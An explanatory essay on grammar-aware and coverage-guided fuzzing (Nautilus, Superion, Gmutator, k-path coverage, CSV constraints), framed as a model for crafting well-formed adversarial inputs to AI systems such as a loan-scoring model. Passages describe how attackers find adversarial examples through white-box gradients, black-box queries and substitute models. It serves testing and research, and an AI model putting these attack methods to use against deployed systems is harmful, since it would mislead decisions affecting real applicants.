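# Grammar-aware fuzzing as a model for well-formed adversarial inputs to AI systems

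## Background on fuzzing, grammars and adversarial inputs

Fuzzing is an automated method of testing software. A fuzzer generates many inputs, runs the target program on each and watches for failures such as crashes. Many programs accept only inputs in a particular format, so a grammar-aware fuzzer uses a written description of that format to generate inputs the program will accept. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they search for adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Some of these inputs must also follow a format. For example, a loan application has fixed fields, and an altered application that no bank would process is of little use for testing a bank's model.

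Fuzzing takes its name from `fuzz`, a program that Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them was working from home over a dial-up line during a storm, and noise on the line kept adding stray characters to the commands. Such noise was normal, but it was unusual for the stray characters to crash ordinary programs. They wrote `fuzz` to produce streams of random characters and ran it against 88 standard utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On the six versions they tested reasonably fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung.

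Fuzzing is still in daily use, now alongside language models that read code and look for bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. From April to September 2026, the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, found 37 vulnerabilities that developers later fixed, and the language-model system, BigSleep, found 45. Only about a quarter of the bugs overlapped, though the overlap was nearer 60% in a separate experiment on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. By either figure, each system finds many bugs that the other misses.

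### From characters to core logic

A stream of random characters is a reasonable test for a program that will process almost any text, but a poor one for a program whose input has structure. An example of the second kind is a small calculator that lets the user name values, so that `rate = 4` followed by `rate + 3` prints 7. Such a program usually works in stages.

The lexer groups the characters into units (names, numbers and operators). If `#` belongs to no unit, the lexer rejects the line `rate # 3`. The parser arranges the units into a structure, and it rejects `rate + * 3` because an operator stands where a value should be. The semantic checks then enforce domain rules that go beyond grammar. The line `rat + 3` is grammatical, but the calculator rejects it because `rat` has no value. Only a line that passes all these stages reaches the core logic, which does the arithmetic and stores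 the result. A tester would hope to find bugs there, such as a mistake in the handling of very large numbers.

An input is syntactically valid if the grammar or parser of its format accepts it, and semantically valid if it satisfies the domain's further rules. A well-formed input is both. *NAUTILUS* (Aschermann, Jauernig and colleagues, 2019) describes how interpreters for scripting languages check a script's syntax and then its semantics before executing any of it. Small random changes to a script, such as flipping single bits, mostly exercise the parser's error handling.

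In real software, the boundary between the stages is less clear. In *Grammar-based Whitebox Fuzzing*, Godefroid, Kieżun and Levin (2007) worked with Internet Explorer 7's JavaScript interpreter. The official JavaScript grammar allows `break` anywhere in a function body, but the interpreter's parser accepts it only inside loops and `switch` blocks, so the parser can reject a script that conforms to the grammar.

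### The odds against random characters

How unlikely is it that random characters get through? Suppose the calculator is waiting for a sum of the form digit+digit+digit, such as `3+4+5`, and the fuzzer types five characters at random from the 95 printable ones on a standard keyboard. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 strings of the right form and 95^5 = 7,737,809,375 possible strings, so the probability is

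1000 / 95^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1.3 in ten million. A fuzzer would need some 7.7 million attempts, on average, for one such sum. Computers are fast, and 7.7 million attempts at a five-character string may be affordable. The trouble is how the odds change with length. Each further `+digit` adds two characters, of which one must be a plus sign and the other one of ten digits, and so divides the probability by 95² / 10, roughly 900. A sum of five digits already has odds of about 1.6 in ten trillion.

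The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* has a similar calculation for web addresses. With 96 possible characters, the chance that a random string begins with `http://` is 1 in 96^7, or about 1 in 75 trillion. A fuzzer that starts from a valid 38-character address and makes one random edit at a time needs only around 11,000 attempts to turn `http` into `https`. It has to choose insertion out of three kinds of edit, then the letter `s`, then the right position.

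### Grammars and derivation trees

The other way round the problem is to write the format down. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that rewrite named placeholders into text or further placeholders, and so define which strings belong to a format. Leaving the named values aside, four rules are enough for a calculator that adds:

```
<expr>   ::= <term> | <term>+<expr>
<term>   ::= <number> | (<expr>)
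<number> ::= <digit> | <digit><number>
<digit>  ::= 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

The names in angle brackets are placeholders, called nonterminals, and a vertical bar separates alternatives. To produce a string, we start with `<expr>` and replace each placeholder with one of its alternatives until none remain. For example, `<expr>` can become `<term>+<expr>`, then `<number>+<expr>`, `<digit>+<expr>` and `3+<expr>`, and after six more replacements `3+45`. Because the rules are recursive (an `<expr>` can contain another `<expr>`), the string could grow forever. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* builds a complete fuzzer on this procedure, choosing alternatives at random and capping the number of unreplaced placeholders to prevent endless growth.

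Aschermann and colleagues define a grammar as a tuple G = (N, T, R, S). N is the finite set of nonterminals, and T is the finite set of terminals, the symbols that stay in the final string. R is the set of rules A → α, where A is a single nonterminal and α is any sequence of terminals and nonterminals. S is the nonterminal from which every derivation starts. In the calculator's grammar, N has four members, T has thirteen (ten digits, the plus sign and two brackets), and S is `<expr>`. The grammar is called "context-free" because A stands alone on the left-hand side of each rule, so the rule applies whatever symbols surround A. This makes generation simple, but it also means that the grammar has no general way to require a name in one place to match a name somewhere else, which is the sort of rule that `rat + 3` broke.

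A derivation tree records which rules produced a given string. For `3+45` it looks like this:

```
<expr>
├── <term> ── <number> ── <digit> ── 3
├── +
└── <expr> ── <term> ── <number>
                        ├── <digit> ── 4
                        └── <number> ── <digit> ── 5
```

Reading the ends of the branches from top to bottom gives back the string. The tree is useful to a fuzzer because it shows which parts can be replaced while keeping the string in the format. For example, the lower `<expr>`, which now yields `45`, can be replaced with any other `<expr>`. Using `(1+1)` gives `3+(1+1)`, which is still in the format. Deleting a random character from `3+(1+1)` can produce a string that isn't.

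The odds are better if we count every valid string, not just sums shaped like `3+4+5`. The four rules allow 132,310 five-character strings, including those with brackets, so a random string is valid about once in 58,000 attempts. But 100,000 of those strings are plain five-digit numbers, so the first valid inputs that random typing finds will usually be the ones with the least structure, which don't test addition at all.

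### Seeds, coverage and oracles

Most current fuzzers start from example inputs. A seed is an input from which the fuzzer makes others, and the corpus is the set of inputs it keeps. Mutation means changing a seed to make a new input, for example by deleting a character, swapping two blocks or copying in a piece of another seed. Coverage measures how much of the target, usually its code, a set of inputs has exercised. American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer released in 2013, used coverage to guide the whole process. Its successors share a basic loop, which *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) describes. The fuzzer picks a seed from the corpus, mutates it and runs the target on the result. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus as a new seed.

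Godefroid and colleagues tested how much grammatical validity helps inputs reach the code generator, the deepest stage they examined in Internet Explorer's JavaScript interpreter. They ran each strategy for two hours. Of the inputs made by randomly modifying 50 seed scripts, 17.6% reached the code generator, compared with 72.2% of those generated from the JavaScript grammar. Combining the grammar with an analysis of the branches the interpreter took on each run raised the share to 80.7%.

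Scripts that reach a stage may still exercise little of its code, however. Those written from the grammar alone executed 11.9% of the interpreter's instructions, compared with 14.2% for the randomly modified seeds and 58.8% for the developers' own suite of 2,820 test scripts, which people had written by hand over many years. Every grammar-made script of six lexical units reached the code generator, but only 9% of those with fifty units did, and none with 120. This is partly because a longer random script has more chances to contain something that the grammar allows but the parser rejects, such as certain uses of `break`.

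A fuzzer can find bugs only with an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test has revealed a failure. Miller and colleagues deliberately chose a coarse one. They counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung, and did not check its output if it ended normally. A calculator that printed 8 for `3+4` would have passed. Crash oracles remain popular because they require no knowledge of what the program is for, but they miss errors of this kind. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns software that violates the implicit rules of how it should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An AI model that misjudges a loan application fails much as the calculator does, by returning a wrong answer without crashing.

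### Adversarial inputs and what an attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. "Adversarial input" is a slightly wider term, since an attacker may also write the input from scratch. The subject became famous after 2013, when researchers showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could alter a neural network's classification of it. Two groups had already demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004. A modified spam message has to remain readable to be useful to the spammer.

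Suppose a model scores loan applications from 0 to 1 and the bank approves anything above 0.5. An application scores 0.49, then 0.51 after the applicant changes "months at current address" from 11 to 12. If that month has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay, the right decision is the same for both versions, and the model got one of them wrong. If the applicant had instead doubled the stated income, the right decision might well have changed too, and the new score would not be evidence of an error. The requirement that a change leave the correct answer the same is usually called label preservation.

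How an attacker would find that one month depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In what NIST calls a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how a small change in each field would move the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. If the model returns scores, a move from 0.49 to 0.495 shows that a change was in the right direction. If it returns only decisions, the attacker sees "declined" at both 0.1 and 0.499 and learns something only when the decision flips. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting inputs on the real one.

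Fuzzing uses the terms black-box, white-box and gray-box somewhat differently from work on attacking AI models. Hodován and Kiss (2026), in *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++*, call a fuzzer black-box if it has only the target's inputs and outputs, white-box if it has the source code, and gray-box if it gets some light feedback from inside the target, usually coverage. A gray-box attacker on a model has partial knowledge of it, such as its architecture but not its parameters, and need not get any signal from inside the model on each run.

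In practice, attackers may not need optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Tokens resemble the units a lexer produces, but their vocabulary usually comes from statistics over a large body of text rather than from a format's grammar, so a token can begin or end in the middle of a number or a name.

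### What takes the parser's place

A fuzzer has to generate valid inputs because the parser rejects invalid ones. But a model by itself usually rejects nothing. The loan model will return a score for an applicant aged minus four, and a language model will continue almost any string of tokens. This raises the questions of what replaces the parser when the target is a model, and whether the fuzzer's method is still useful.

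Several things may play the parser's role for an AI system. Ordinary software often checks inputs before they reach the model, as when a web form rejects negative ages. In other cases, the input is constrained by what it has to do afterwards. NIST cites two network security papers showing that attacks designed for continuous data such as images do not transfer readily to constrained settings, because they produce examples that could not exist there. For an altered sentence, the only check may be a reader's judgment of whether it still means the same thing.

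The benefit of valid inputs is harder to predict for neural networks. In the JavaScript interpreter, valid scripts reached code that malformed ones seldom did, and testers could measure the gain by counting the extra code reached. A neural network runs much the same arithmetic on a sensible application as on an absurd one. Any advantage of valid inputs must therefore come from exposing failures that could actually happen, and it must outweigh the effort of keeping the inputs valid.

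## Generating syntactically valid inputs with a grammar and coverage feedback

Once the calculator's four rules are written down, a few dozen lines of code are enough to generate valid inputs. The program starts from `<expr>` and replaces placeholders until none remain, recording the derivation tree as it goes. The main difficulty is choosing which rule to apply to each placeholder. Careless choices can produce trees that never stop growing, or the same few inputs over and over.

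### Keeping the tree finite

Suppose the generator tosses a fair coin for every choice between two rules. An `<expr>` then has a 50% chance of adding another `<expr>` after a plus sign, and its `<term>` has a 50% chance of containing another `<expr>` in brackets. Each `<expr>` therefore produces one new `<expr>` on average. At this average, generation ends with probability 1, but the average string length is infinite because a few strings are enormous. At any higher average, some trees would never stop growing.

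The usual fix is to limit depth. *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*, by Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, describes a generator that considers the smallest tree each placeholder can produce. In the calculator's grammar, `<digit>` needs one level below it, `<number>` two, `<term>` three and `<expr>` four. At each choice, the generator considers only the rules whose smallest completion fits in the remaining levels. An `<expr>` with four levels left must become a single `<term>`, because `<term>+<expr>` would need five. Grammarinator, the generator that Hodován and Kiss built into a successor of American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), also limits the number of leaves.

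A grammar written for a parser may need adjusting before it can generate useful inputs. Such grammars often leave out spaces because parsers ignore them, so a generator that simply joins the leaves of the derivation tree can turn `return 1` into `return1`. Aschermann and colleagues added spaces to a few key rules by hand, while Grammarinator inserts them in a separate final step.

### The bias of choosing rules at random

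Coin tosses also produce a lopsided mix of inputs. Aschermann and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar for a tiny programming language:

```
<prog>   ::= <stmt> | <stmt>;<prog>
<stmt>   ::= return 1 | <var>=<expr>
<var>    ::= a
<expr>   ::= <number> | <expr>+<expr>
<number> ::= 1 | 2
```

If the generator picks each rule for `<stmt>` half the time, half of all statements are `return 1`. The other half are spread across infinitely many possible assignments. If it also picks each rule for `<prog>` half the time, a quarter of all programs consist only of `return 1`. This bias comes from how the grammar's author happened to write the rules. Havrikov and colleagues give a more extreme example, a grammar that reaches the ten digits through a chain of two-way choices ("0 or something later", "1 or something later" and so on). It accepts the same digits as the calculator's grammar, but produces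 0 half the time and 9 only once in 512.

Uniform sampling corrects this by counting trees. In the tiny language, the number of trees for a single statement grows quickly with the number of rules the generator applies:

| Rules applied | Statements | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return 1` | 1 |
| 4 | `a=1`, `a=2` | 2 |
| 7 | `a=1+1`, `a=1+2` and so on | 4 |
| 10 | `a=1+1+1`, `a=1+1+2` and so on | 16 |

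With a limit of ten rules there are 23 trees, so a uniform sampler should output `return 1` once in 23 statements. At each step, it chooses a rule with probability proportional to the number of trees that rule can still lead to, so its first choice is the assignment rule with probability 22/23. Nautilus, the fuzzer that Aschermann and colleagues built, computes these counts for every placeholder, rule and size before fuzzing begins.

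Sampling uniformly over trees isn't quite the same as sampling uniformly over strings. The 16 trees in the last row yield only eight strings, because the grammar lets `1+1+2` group as (1+1)+2 or 1+(1+2).

In 24-hour runs of Nautilus, replacing coin tosses with uniform sampling significantly improved coverage on only one of four interpreters. Coverage was very similar on two others, and coin tosses did slightly better on the last. The coin-toss version also had a simple filter that dropped recently generated inputs, and Aschermann and colleagues concluded that the extra complexity of uniform sampling was unnecessary.

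In *Gramatron*, Srivastava and Payer (2021) re-examined whether this bias matters. They rewrote each grammar so that its rules list the distinct continuations explicitly, which removes much of the bias, and then generated 100,000 inputs in each of five trials without coverage feedback. The rewritten grammars covered modestly more branches than Nautilus's generator in all three interpreters: 18.5% against 17.3% for Ruby, 3.7% against 3.0% for PHP, and 8.8% against 8.5% for JavaScript. The bias therefore seems to reduce coverage when a generator works without feedback, but a fuzzer that keeps and reworks its best inputs probably recovers much of the difference.

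### Measuring how much of a grammar the inputs cover

A tester who generates a thousand inputs may want to know what the inputs leave out. Counting the grammar rules used doesn't show which combinations of rules are missing. Combinations can matter because an optimising compiler, for example, may have code that runs only when an addition occurs inside a multiplication.

Havrikov and colleagues measure combinations with what they call k-paths. A k-path is a chain of k symbols in which each is the parent of the next in a derivation tree. A symbol that appears at two places in the rules counts as two symbols, so the `<expr>` after a plus sign is different from the `<expr>` inside brackets. The k-path coverage of a set of inputs is then

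(distinct k-paths in the inputs' trees) / (distinct k-paths that the grammar allows).

The calculator's grammar allows 46 2-paths. The tree for `3+45` contains 13 of them, so its 2-path coverage is about 28%. Most of the missing ones are digits, but they also include a plus sign directly inside brackets, which an input such as `(1+1)` would cover. Larger values of k require deeper combinations, and the number of paths grows quickly. A small grammar for JavaScript expressions has 125 2-paths and 10,245 5-paths.

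The measure can also guide input generation. The generator lists all the k-paths, picks one it has not yet covered, and expands a new tree towards it by the shortest route. It completes the rest of the tree at random within the depth limit, then crosses off every k-path in the finished tree, including those it produced by chance.

Havrikov and colleagues compared the k-path generator with Grammarinator on 24 Java programs that read JSON, CSV, web addresses or Markdown. Both tools produced the same number of inputs, and each comparison ran 50 times. With k = 1 the two were about even. The k-path generator covered more branches in 22 of the 24 programs with k = 2, and in 23 with k = 3. At k = 5, covering all the paths took far more inputs (11,409 on average for Markdown). Grammarinator was allowed the same larger number and began to catch up.

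In a separate experiment, sets of inputs with higher k-path coverage tended to have higher branch coverage, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.98 depending on the program. Some of this correlation may reflect the number of inputs, since covering more paths generally takes more inputs. Still, a tester can compute k-path coverage from the grammar and the inputs alone, which makes it useful for targets whose code coverage is unavailable or uninformative.

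### Mutations that keep the syntax intact

Generating every input from scratch wastes what the fuzzer has already learned. If one input got further into the program than any before it, a small variation may get further still. A fuzzer can make such variations without leaving the format by swapping a subtree for another that grew from the same placeholder. Aschermann and colleagues use several mutations that rely on this, including three that are easy to show on the calculator:

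| Mutation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a subtree with a newly generated one | `3+45` | `3+(1+1)` |
| Splice in a subtree from another input, `(8)+1` | `3+45` | `(8)+45` |
| Repeat a recursion | `(7)` | `((((7))))` |

The last mutation works because the `<term>` that yields `(7)` contains another `<term>`, so the fuzzer can repeat that expansion any number of times. Deep nesting is a good test of programs that process nested structures recursively, since each level uses more memory. In the experiments with Nautilus, this mutation found fewer new paths than the others, but it alone found three of the bugs, including a stack overflow in PHP.

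After the first few hours of a run, simple changes seldom reached new code, and splicing together fragments that had each proved interesting became by far the most effective technique. Splicing can fail if the other input contains no subtree of the right kind, so Hodován and Kiss collect subtrees from all the inputs that the fuzzer has flagged as interesting and draw from that pool, favouring rarer subtrees.

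Some "grammar-aware" mutations can produce invalid syntax. In *Superion*, Wang, Chen and colleagues describe an extension of AFL that parses its seeds into trees and swaps subtrees. To keep the tool general, it doesn't check that the subtrees are of the same kind. In the calculator example, it could replace the digit `4` in `3+45` with `(1+1)` and produce `3+(1+1)5`, which the parser would reject. Even a swap between matching placeholders preserves only the syntax, and can easily move a name away from the line that gave it a value.

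### Shrinking an input

An input that reaches new code usually contains parts that weren't needed to reach it. Removing these parts makes the input faster to run and leaves fewer places where mutation is pointless. Nautilus minimises trees in two passes, checking after each change that the input still reaches the new code and undoing the change if it doesn't.

Suppose `3+(45+6)` was the first input to reach the calculator's code for brackets. The first pass tries to replace each subtree with the smallest one that can grow from the same placeholder, which here is always a single digit, such as `0`. Replacing the whole expression with `0` loses the brackets, so the fuzzer undoes it. Replacing `3` and the `45+6` inside the brackets with `0` keeps them, leaving `0+(0)`. The second pass looks for recursion, where a placeholder contains another of the same name, and tries to replace the outer one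 with the inner one. The outer `<expr>` contains the `<expr>` that yields `(0)`, so the input shrinks to `(0)`. Another step would give `0` and lose the brackets, so minimisation stops.

AFL trims inputs by deleting blocks of bytes without regard to structure. On inputs for libplist, a library that reads a type of XML file, Wang and colleagues found that AFL's method removed 21.7% of the bytes on average and left 74.1% of the inputs grammatical. Their tree-based trimming removed 11.7% and kept all of them grammatical. The broken inputs passed AFL's check because libplist runs the same code on some malformed files as on correct ones, and they then went back into the corpus for further mutation.

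### The coverage-guided loop

These pieces fit together as follows, in a simplified version of how Nautilus works:

```
corpus  = empty list
covered = empty set

try(tree):
    text = leaves of tree, joined in order
    if text ran recently: return
    result = run the target on text
    if the target crashed: save text and return
    new = result.transitions - covered
    if new is empty: return
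    covered = covered + new
    add minimise(tree, new) to corpus

repeat 1000 times:
    try(generate(start symbol))

repeat until time runs out:
    tree = pick from corpus
    try(mutate(tree, corpus))
    occasionally: try(generate(start symbol))
```

The transitions are jumps between blocks of the target's code, and a compiler pass adds the instructions that record them. The fuzzer generates its own first thousand inputs, so it needs no examples. It stores the corpus as trees, so it never has to parse an input.

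Nautilus's fuzzing of mruby, a small Ruby interpreter, shows what a grammar and coverage feedback can do together that neither could do alone. Nautilus assembled a fragment that calls a method on every object in existence. Ordinarily, a method call works only if the fuzzer guesses both a valid method name and an object that has that method. With this fragment in the corpus, it only had to guess the name. Each correct guess reached new code, so the fuzzer kept it and varied the arguments, and it found two vulnerabilities this way. A fuzzer with a grammar but no feedback could have generated the fragment but would have had no basis for keeping it.

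### How much the grammar and the feedback each contribute

Godefroid and colleagues combined a grammar with a kind of feedback that takes more computation. They started with whitebox fuzzing, which runs the program on an input and records the condition that the input met at each branch. The fuzzer then negates one of these conditions, keeps the earlier ones, and uses a constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions) to find an input that fits. In principle, each solution makes the program follow a new path. With structured inputs, however, most of those paths are of little use for testing. In Internet Explorer 7's JavaScript interpreter, 99.7% of the conditions came from the lexer and parser.

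The improved version records conditions on whole units, such as names and brackets, and the solver may return only inputs that the grammar accepts. Take the valid script `function f(){ }`. If the fuzzer negates the condition that the fourth unit is a closing bracket, the grammar allows only a parameter name there, and the solver completes the script as something like `function f(x){ }`. If the fuzzer negates the condition that the third unit is an opening bracket, no valid script exists, so it can abandon that line of search at once. In the experiments, 29% of the conditions were impossible in this way.

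In its two hours, each strategy covered this share of the code generator's instructions:

| Strategy | Inputs tried | Code generator covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seeds, unmodified | 50 | 50.9% |
| Whitebox, no grammar | 6,883 | 53.5% |
| Random strings from the grammar | 7,837 | 61.2% |
| Whitebox with grammar | 2,378 | 81.5% |

Without the grammar, two hours of whitebox fuzzing barely improved on the seeds. Giving the fuzzer the language's tokens but not its grammar didn't help either (53.0%, not in the table). The experiment covers only one program, but the large differences suggest that a grammar and knowledge of the program's branches help much more together than separately.

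Nautilus's cheaper feedback points the same way. Aschermann and colleagues ran their fuzzer, the same fuzzer with its feedback switched off, and AFL on four interpreters. Each ran 20 times for 24 hours on a single core. To make the comparison fair, they gave AFL 1,000 inputs generated from the grammar as seeds, along with a dictionary of the keywords and names in the grammar. The mean branch coverage was:

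| Target | Seeds only | AFL | Nautilus, no feedback | Nautilus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChakraCore (JavaScript) | 14.7% | 15.8% | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| mruby | 25.7% | 28.0% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| PHP | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Lua | 39.4% | 54.4% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

On every target, Nautilus's worst run beat AFL's best. IFuzzer, an older grammar-based fuzzer that handles only JavaScript, reached 15.9% coverage on ChakraCore, about the same as AFL. The version of Nautilus without feedback also represents older grammar fuzzers that need hand-written generators. In Aschermann and colleagues' figures for Lua, AFL, which uses feedback but no grammar, did better than this version, although they write that this version improved on AFL in all cases.

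Nautilus found 13 new bugs in the four interpreters, partly because its developers used their knowledge of where bugs were likely to be when customizing the grammars. They replaced the rules for identifiers with lists of real names from each language's documentation or from the program itself, and cut down the rules for strings and numbers so that the fuzzer wouldn't spend time on uninteresting ones. For one campaign on mruby, they found that almost no past security bugs depended on unusual strings or numbers, so they wrote a grammar with very few strings or numbers.

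Wang and colleagues tested Superion for longer, about three months, on libplist and three JavaScript engines. Superion started from files collected from the internet and from the test suites of two of the engines. On average across the four programs, it covered 16.7 percentage points more lines and 8.8 points more functions than AFL. It found 34 new bugs, 22 of them security vulnerabilities, while AFL found six of the 34.

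The results by format are more informative than the total. AFL found five of Superion's 11 bugs in libplist, where the XML grammar has only eight symbols, but just one of 23 for JavaScript, whose grammar has 98. This fits the idea that a grammar matters more when the format is stricter. But Wang and colleagues did no statistical tests, citing the resources such long runs require, and two formats are too few to establish the pattern.

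Even with a grammar, only about two in every thousand of Superion's mutated inputs reached new code.

### Where coverage misleads

The loop keeps an input only if it reaches new code, on the assumption that reaching new code brings the fuzzer closer to bugs. In March 2026, Ivan Fratric of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, used a bug in libxslt to show how this assumption can fail. This library runs XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. To trigger the bug, a script must, among other things, call `document()` and pass the result to `generate-id()`.

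Suppose the corpus already contains one script that calls `document()` and another that calls `generate-id()` on something else. Together they run all the code that the buggy script would run. If the fuzzer splices them into a single script that makes both calls separately, it gets closer to the bug but reaches no new code, so it discards the script. With only two functions to chain, random splicing will probably find the right combination eventually. With three or more, the fuzzer needs several lucky changes in a row, because it discards the intermediate scripts that reach no new code.

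A fuzzer that tracked how data flows from one function to another could recognise the combination as new, but Fratric knew of no practical implementation. The k-path measure might help in this case, because one call is nested inside the other. It would require a grammar with a separate placeholder for each function call and a large enough k, and it would miss a script that stored the inner call's result in a variable first.

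Fratric also complains that the corpus becomes repetitive. When a mutated input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves the whole input, including the large part that the mutation did not change. Descendants of one early input can fill the corpus with near-copies. Minimising every input as far as possible would reduce the duplication, but in Fratric's experience, keeping some of the surrounding material works better. The fuzzer Jackalope therefore stops minimising an input once it is down to a set number of units.

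The remedy that Fratric proposes is to keep starting again:

1. Start a fuzzer with an empty corpus and run it for a time T.
2. Exchange inputs with a server that stores the finds of all earlier fuzzers, so that each side receives the inputs for any coverage it lacks.
3. Run for another T on the combined corpus, send any new inputs to the server, shut the fuzzer down and return to step 1.

Each new fuzzer spends the first half of its run building a corpus from scratch and the second half combining it with those of its predecessors. To test the idea, Fratric ran four sessions on an older version of libxslt, each for a week on one machine. Two ran without restarts and found five and two unique crashes. The other two used restarts, with T set to one hour and ten minutes respectively. Both found more unique crashes than either uninterrupted session, and found them sooner, with the one-hour setting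 doing best.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The two ordinary sessions differed by a factor of two and a half despite identical settings, so we can't infer much about the size of the benefit from a single run of each restart setting. Different crashes can also stem from the same bug.

A fuzzer that has stopped making progress can also try larger changes. Srivastava and Payer's fuzzer, Gramatron, usually mutates an input by replacing everything from a chosen point to the end instead of a single subtree. They tested it against two versions of Nautilus on ten known bugs, three of which had complex triggers. Gramatron beat one version on all three complex bugs and the other on two. On the seven simple bugs, it was faster than one version on four and faster than the other on three, about what one would expect from equally good tools. Large changes may therefore help mainly when a bug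 requires a combination of conditions, as the libxslt bug does, though three bugs are very few to judge by.

### The case for slightly invalid inputs

A generator that strictly follows the grammar cannot reveal that a program accepts invalid inputs. If the calculator evaluated `(3+4` instead of rejecting it, no input generated from the four rules would expose the bug. Similarly, finding out whether the web form in front of a loan model accepts slightly invalid applications requires submitting one.

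Experiments on valid inputs show signs of this drawback. Godefroid and colleagues got the best coverage of the JavaScript interpreter's lexer, 35.4%, with a strategy that used the language's tokens but not its grammar, compared with 24.8% for the full grammar-based version. In Superion's runs, flipping random bits was at first the most productive mutation, partly because broken inputs reached error-handling code that valid ones never reach.

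Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson (2024), in *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers*, built a tool for producing inputs that are only just invalid. Gmutator makes random changes to the grammar and then generates inputs from the altered version. It may let a symbol repeat any number of times or not appear at all, allow two alternatives one after the other, offer a different rule as an extra choice, or let in characters that the original excluded. If it made the closing bracket in the calculator's grammar repeatable in this way, the generator could produce `(3+4` and `(3+4))` as well as `(3+4)`. Every change widens the language:

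L(G) ⊆ L(G′),

where L(G) is the set of strings that the original grammar allows and L(G′) the set that the altered one allows. Most of an input can therefore stay valid, with a fault in just one or two places. By default, Gmutator makes three changes to the grammar, generates 40 inputs from the result, and starts again from the original.

Bendrissou and colleagues compared Gmutator with plain Grammarinator and with a cruder method that makes one to three random edits to the text of a valid Grammarinator input. They tested 12 programs that read JSON, web addresses, XML or the programming language Lua, running each tool on each program three times for 24 hours. They used a parser built from the original grammar as an oracle, and treated an input as a possible bug if this parser rejected it but the program accepted it.

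Grammarinator found no such inputs, as expected, and the other two tools found them in 11 of the 12 programs. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Bendrissou and colleagues reported 17 problems, of which developers had fixed nine and confirmed four. Three of the 17 were mistakes in the published grammars, including an XML grammar that wrongly forbade tag names beginning with an underscore. The most serious problem, which received a critical security rating, was in the download tool Wget, which misread part of the user name in certain web addresses as the host name. The standard permits those addresses, so Wget's error was in misreading them, not in being too lenient.

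A mismatch between a program and the grammar isn't always a bug. The JSON library Parson accepts `[true, ]`, which has a stray comma. Its developers acknowledged this but decided to leave it, on the principle that a program should be permissive in what it accepts. A tester who judged only by the grammar would count it as a failure.

Altering the grammar had little advantage over editing the text. Neither tool found a discrepancy that the other missed, and overall code coverage was similar for all three. Gmutator reached some code that random edits would hardly ever reach, such as the check in Lua's interpreter for dividing by minus one, while random edits reached error-handling code that Gmutator missed. A tester who already has a generator of valid inputs can therefore test the parser as well, with little extra work, by making a few random edits to some of those inputs.

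## Enforcing rules that a grammar cannot express

The input `rat + 3` broke the calculator's rule against using a name that has no value, and a context-free grammar can't express that rule. Many formats have similar rules that tie one part of an input to another. In an XML document, the name in a closing tag must match the name in its opening tag. A program must declare a variable before using it. Every row of a CSV file, which stores a table as plain text, should have the same number of columns. Many files and network messages also contain a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data that lets the receiver detect damage.

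A grammar can enforce such a rule if there are only a few possibilities. For a document that uses only the tags `a` and `b`, one grammar rule can produce `<a>` and `</a>` together, and another can do the same for `b`. But XML allows any number of tag names, so the grammar would need infinitely many of these grammar rules.

### A CSV file with uneven rows

Here is a small grammar for CSV files, where `\n` ends a line and `<char>` stands for any letter or digit:

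```
<file>   ::= <row> | <row><file>
<row>    ::= <fields>\n
<fields> ::= <field> | <field>,<fields>
<field>  ::= <char> | <char><field>
```

A generator that follows these rules can produce this file:

```
name,age
Ana,41,7
Ben
```

Each row is fine by itself, but the rows have two, three and one fields, so the file isn't a proper table. Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*, use CSV as their opening example and give the missing rule. For any two rows r₁ and r₂ in the file,

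number of fields in r₁ = number of fields in r₂.

The uneven file breaks this rule, and the following one satisfies it:

```
name,age
Ana,41
Ben,7
```

Could a tester simply generate files from the grammar and throw away the uneven ones? Suppose a coin toss decides whether a row gets another field. A row then has k fields with probability 1/2^k, and the probability that n rows all have the same number is

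Σₖ (1/2^k)^n = 1 / (2^n − 1).

The share of files that pass is one in seven for three rows and one in 1,023 for ten. Of the ten-row files that pass, all but one in 1,024 have a single column, so filtering mostly keeps files too simple to break the rule.

Real generators have the same problem. In *Input Invariants*, Steinhöfel and Zeller (2022) generated programs from the grammar of a small subset of C, and a C compiler accepted 24% of them. The most common accepted program was a lone semicolon. An XML parser accepted 17% of documents generated from a grammar, but almost all of those consisted of self-closing tags such as `<x/>`, which need no matching closing tag. Of the documents that contained an opening tag, only 0.03% were valid.

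### Building validity into the generator

One way to satisfy a rule is to write a generator that can't break it. For CSV, the generator can choose the number of columns once and give every row that many fields. Programming languages are harder because a fuzzer must also mutate and combine programs without breaking the links between their parts.

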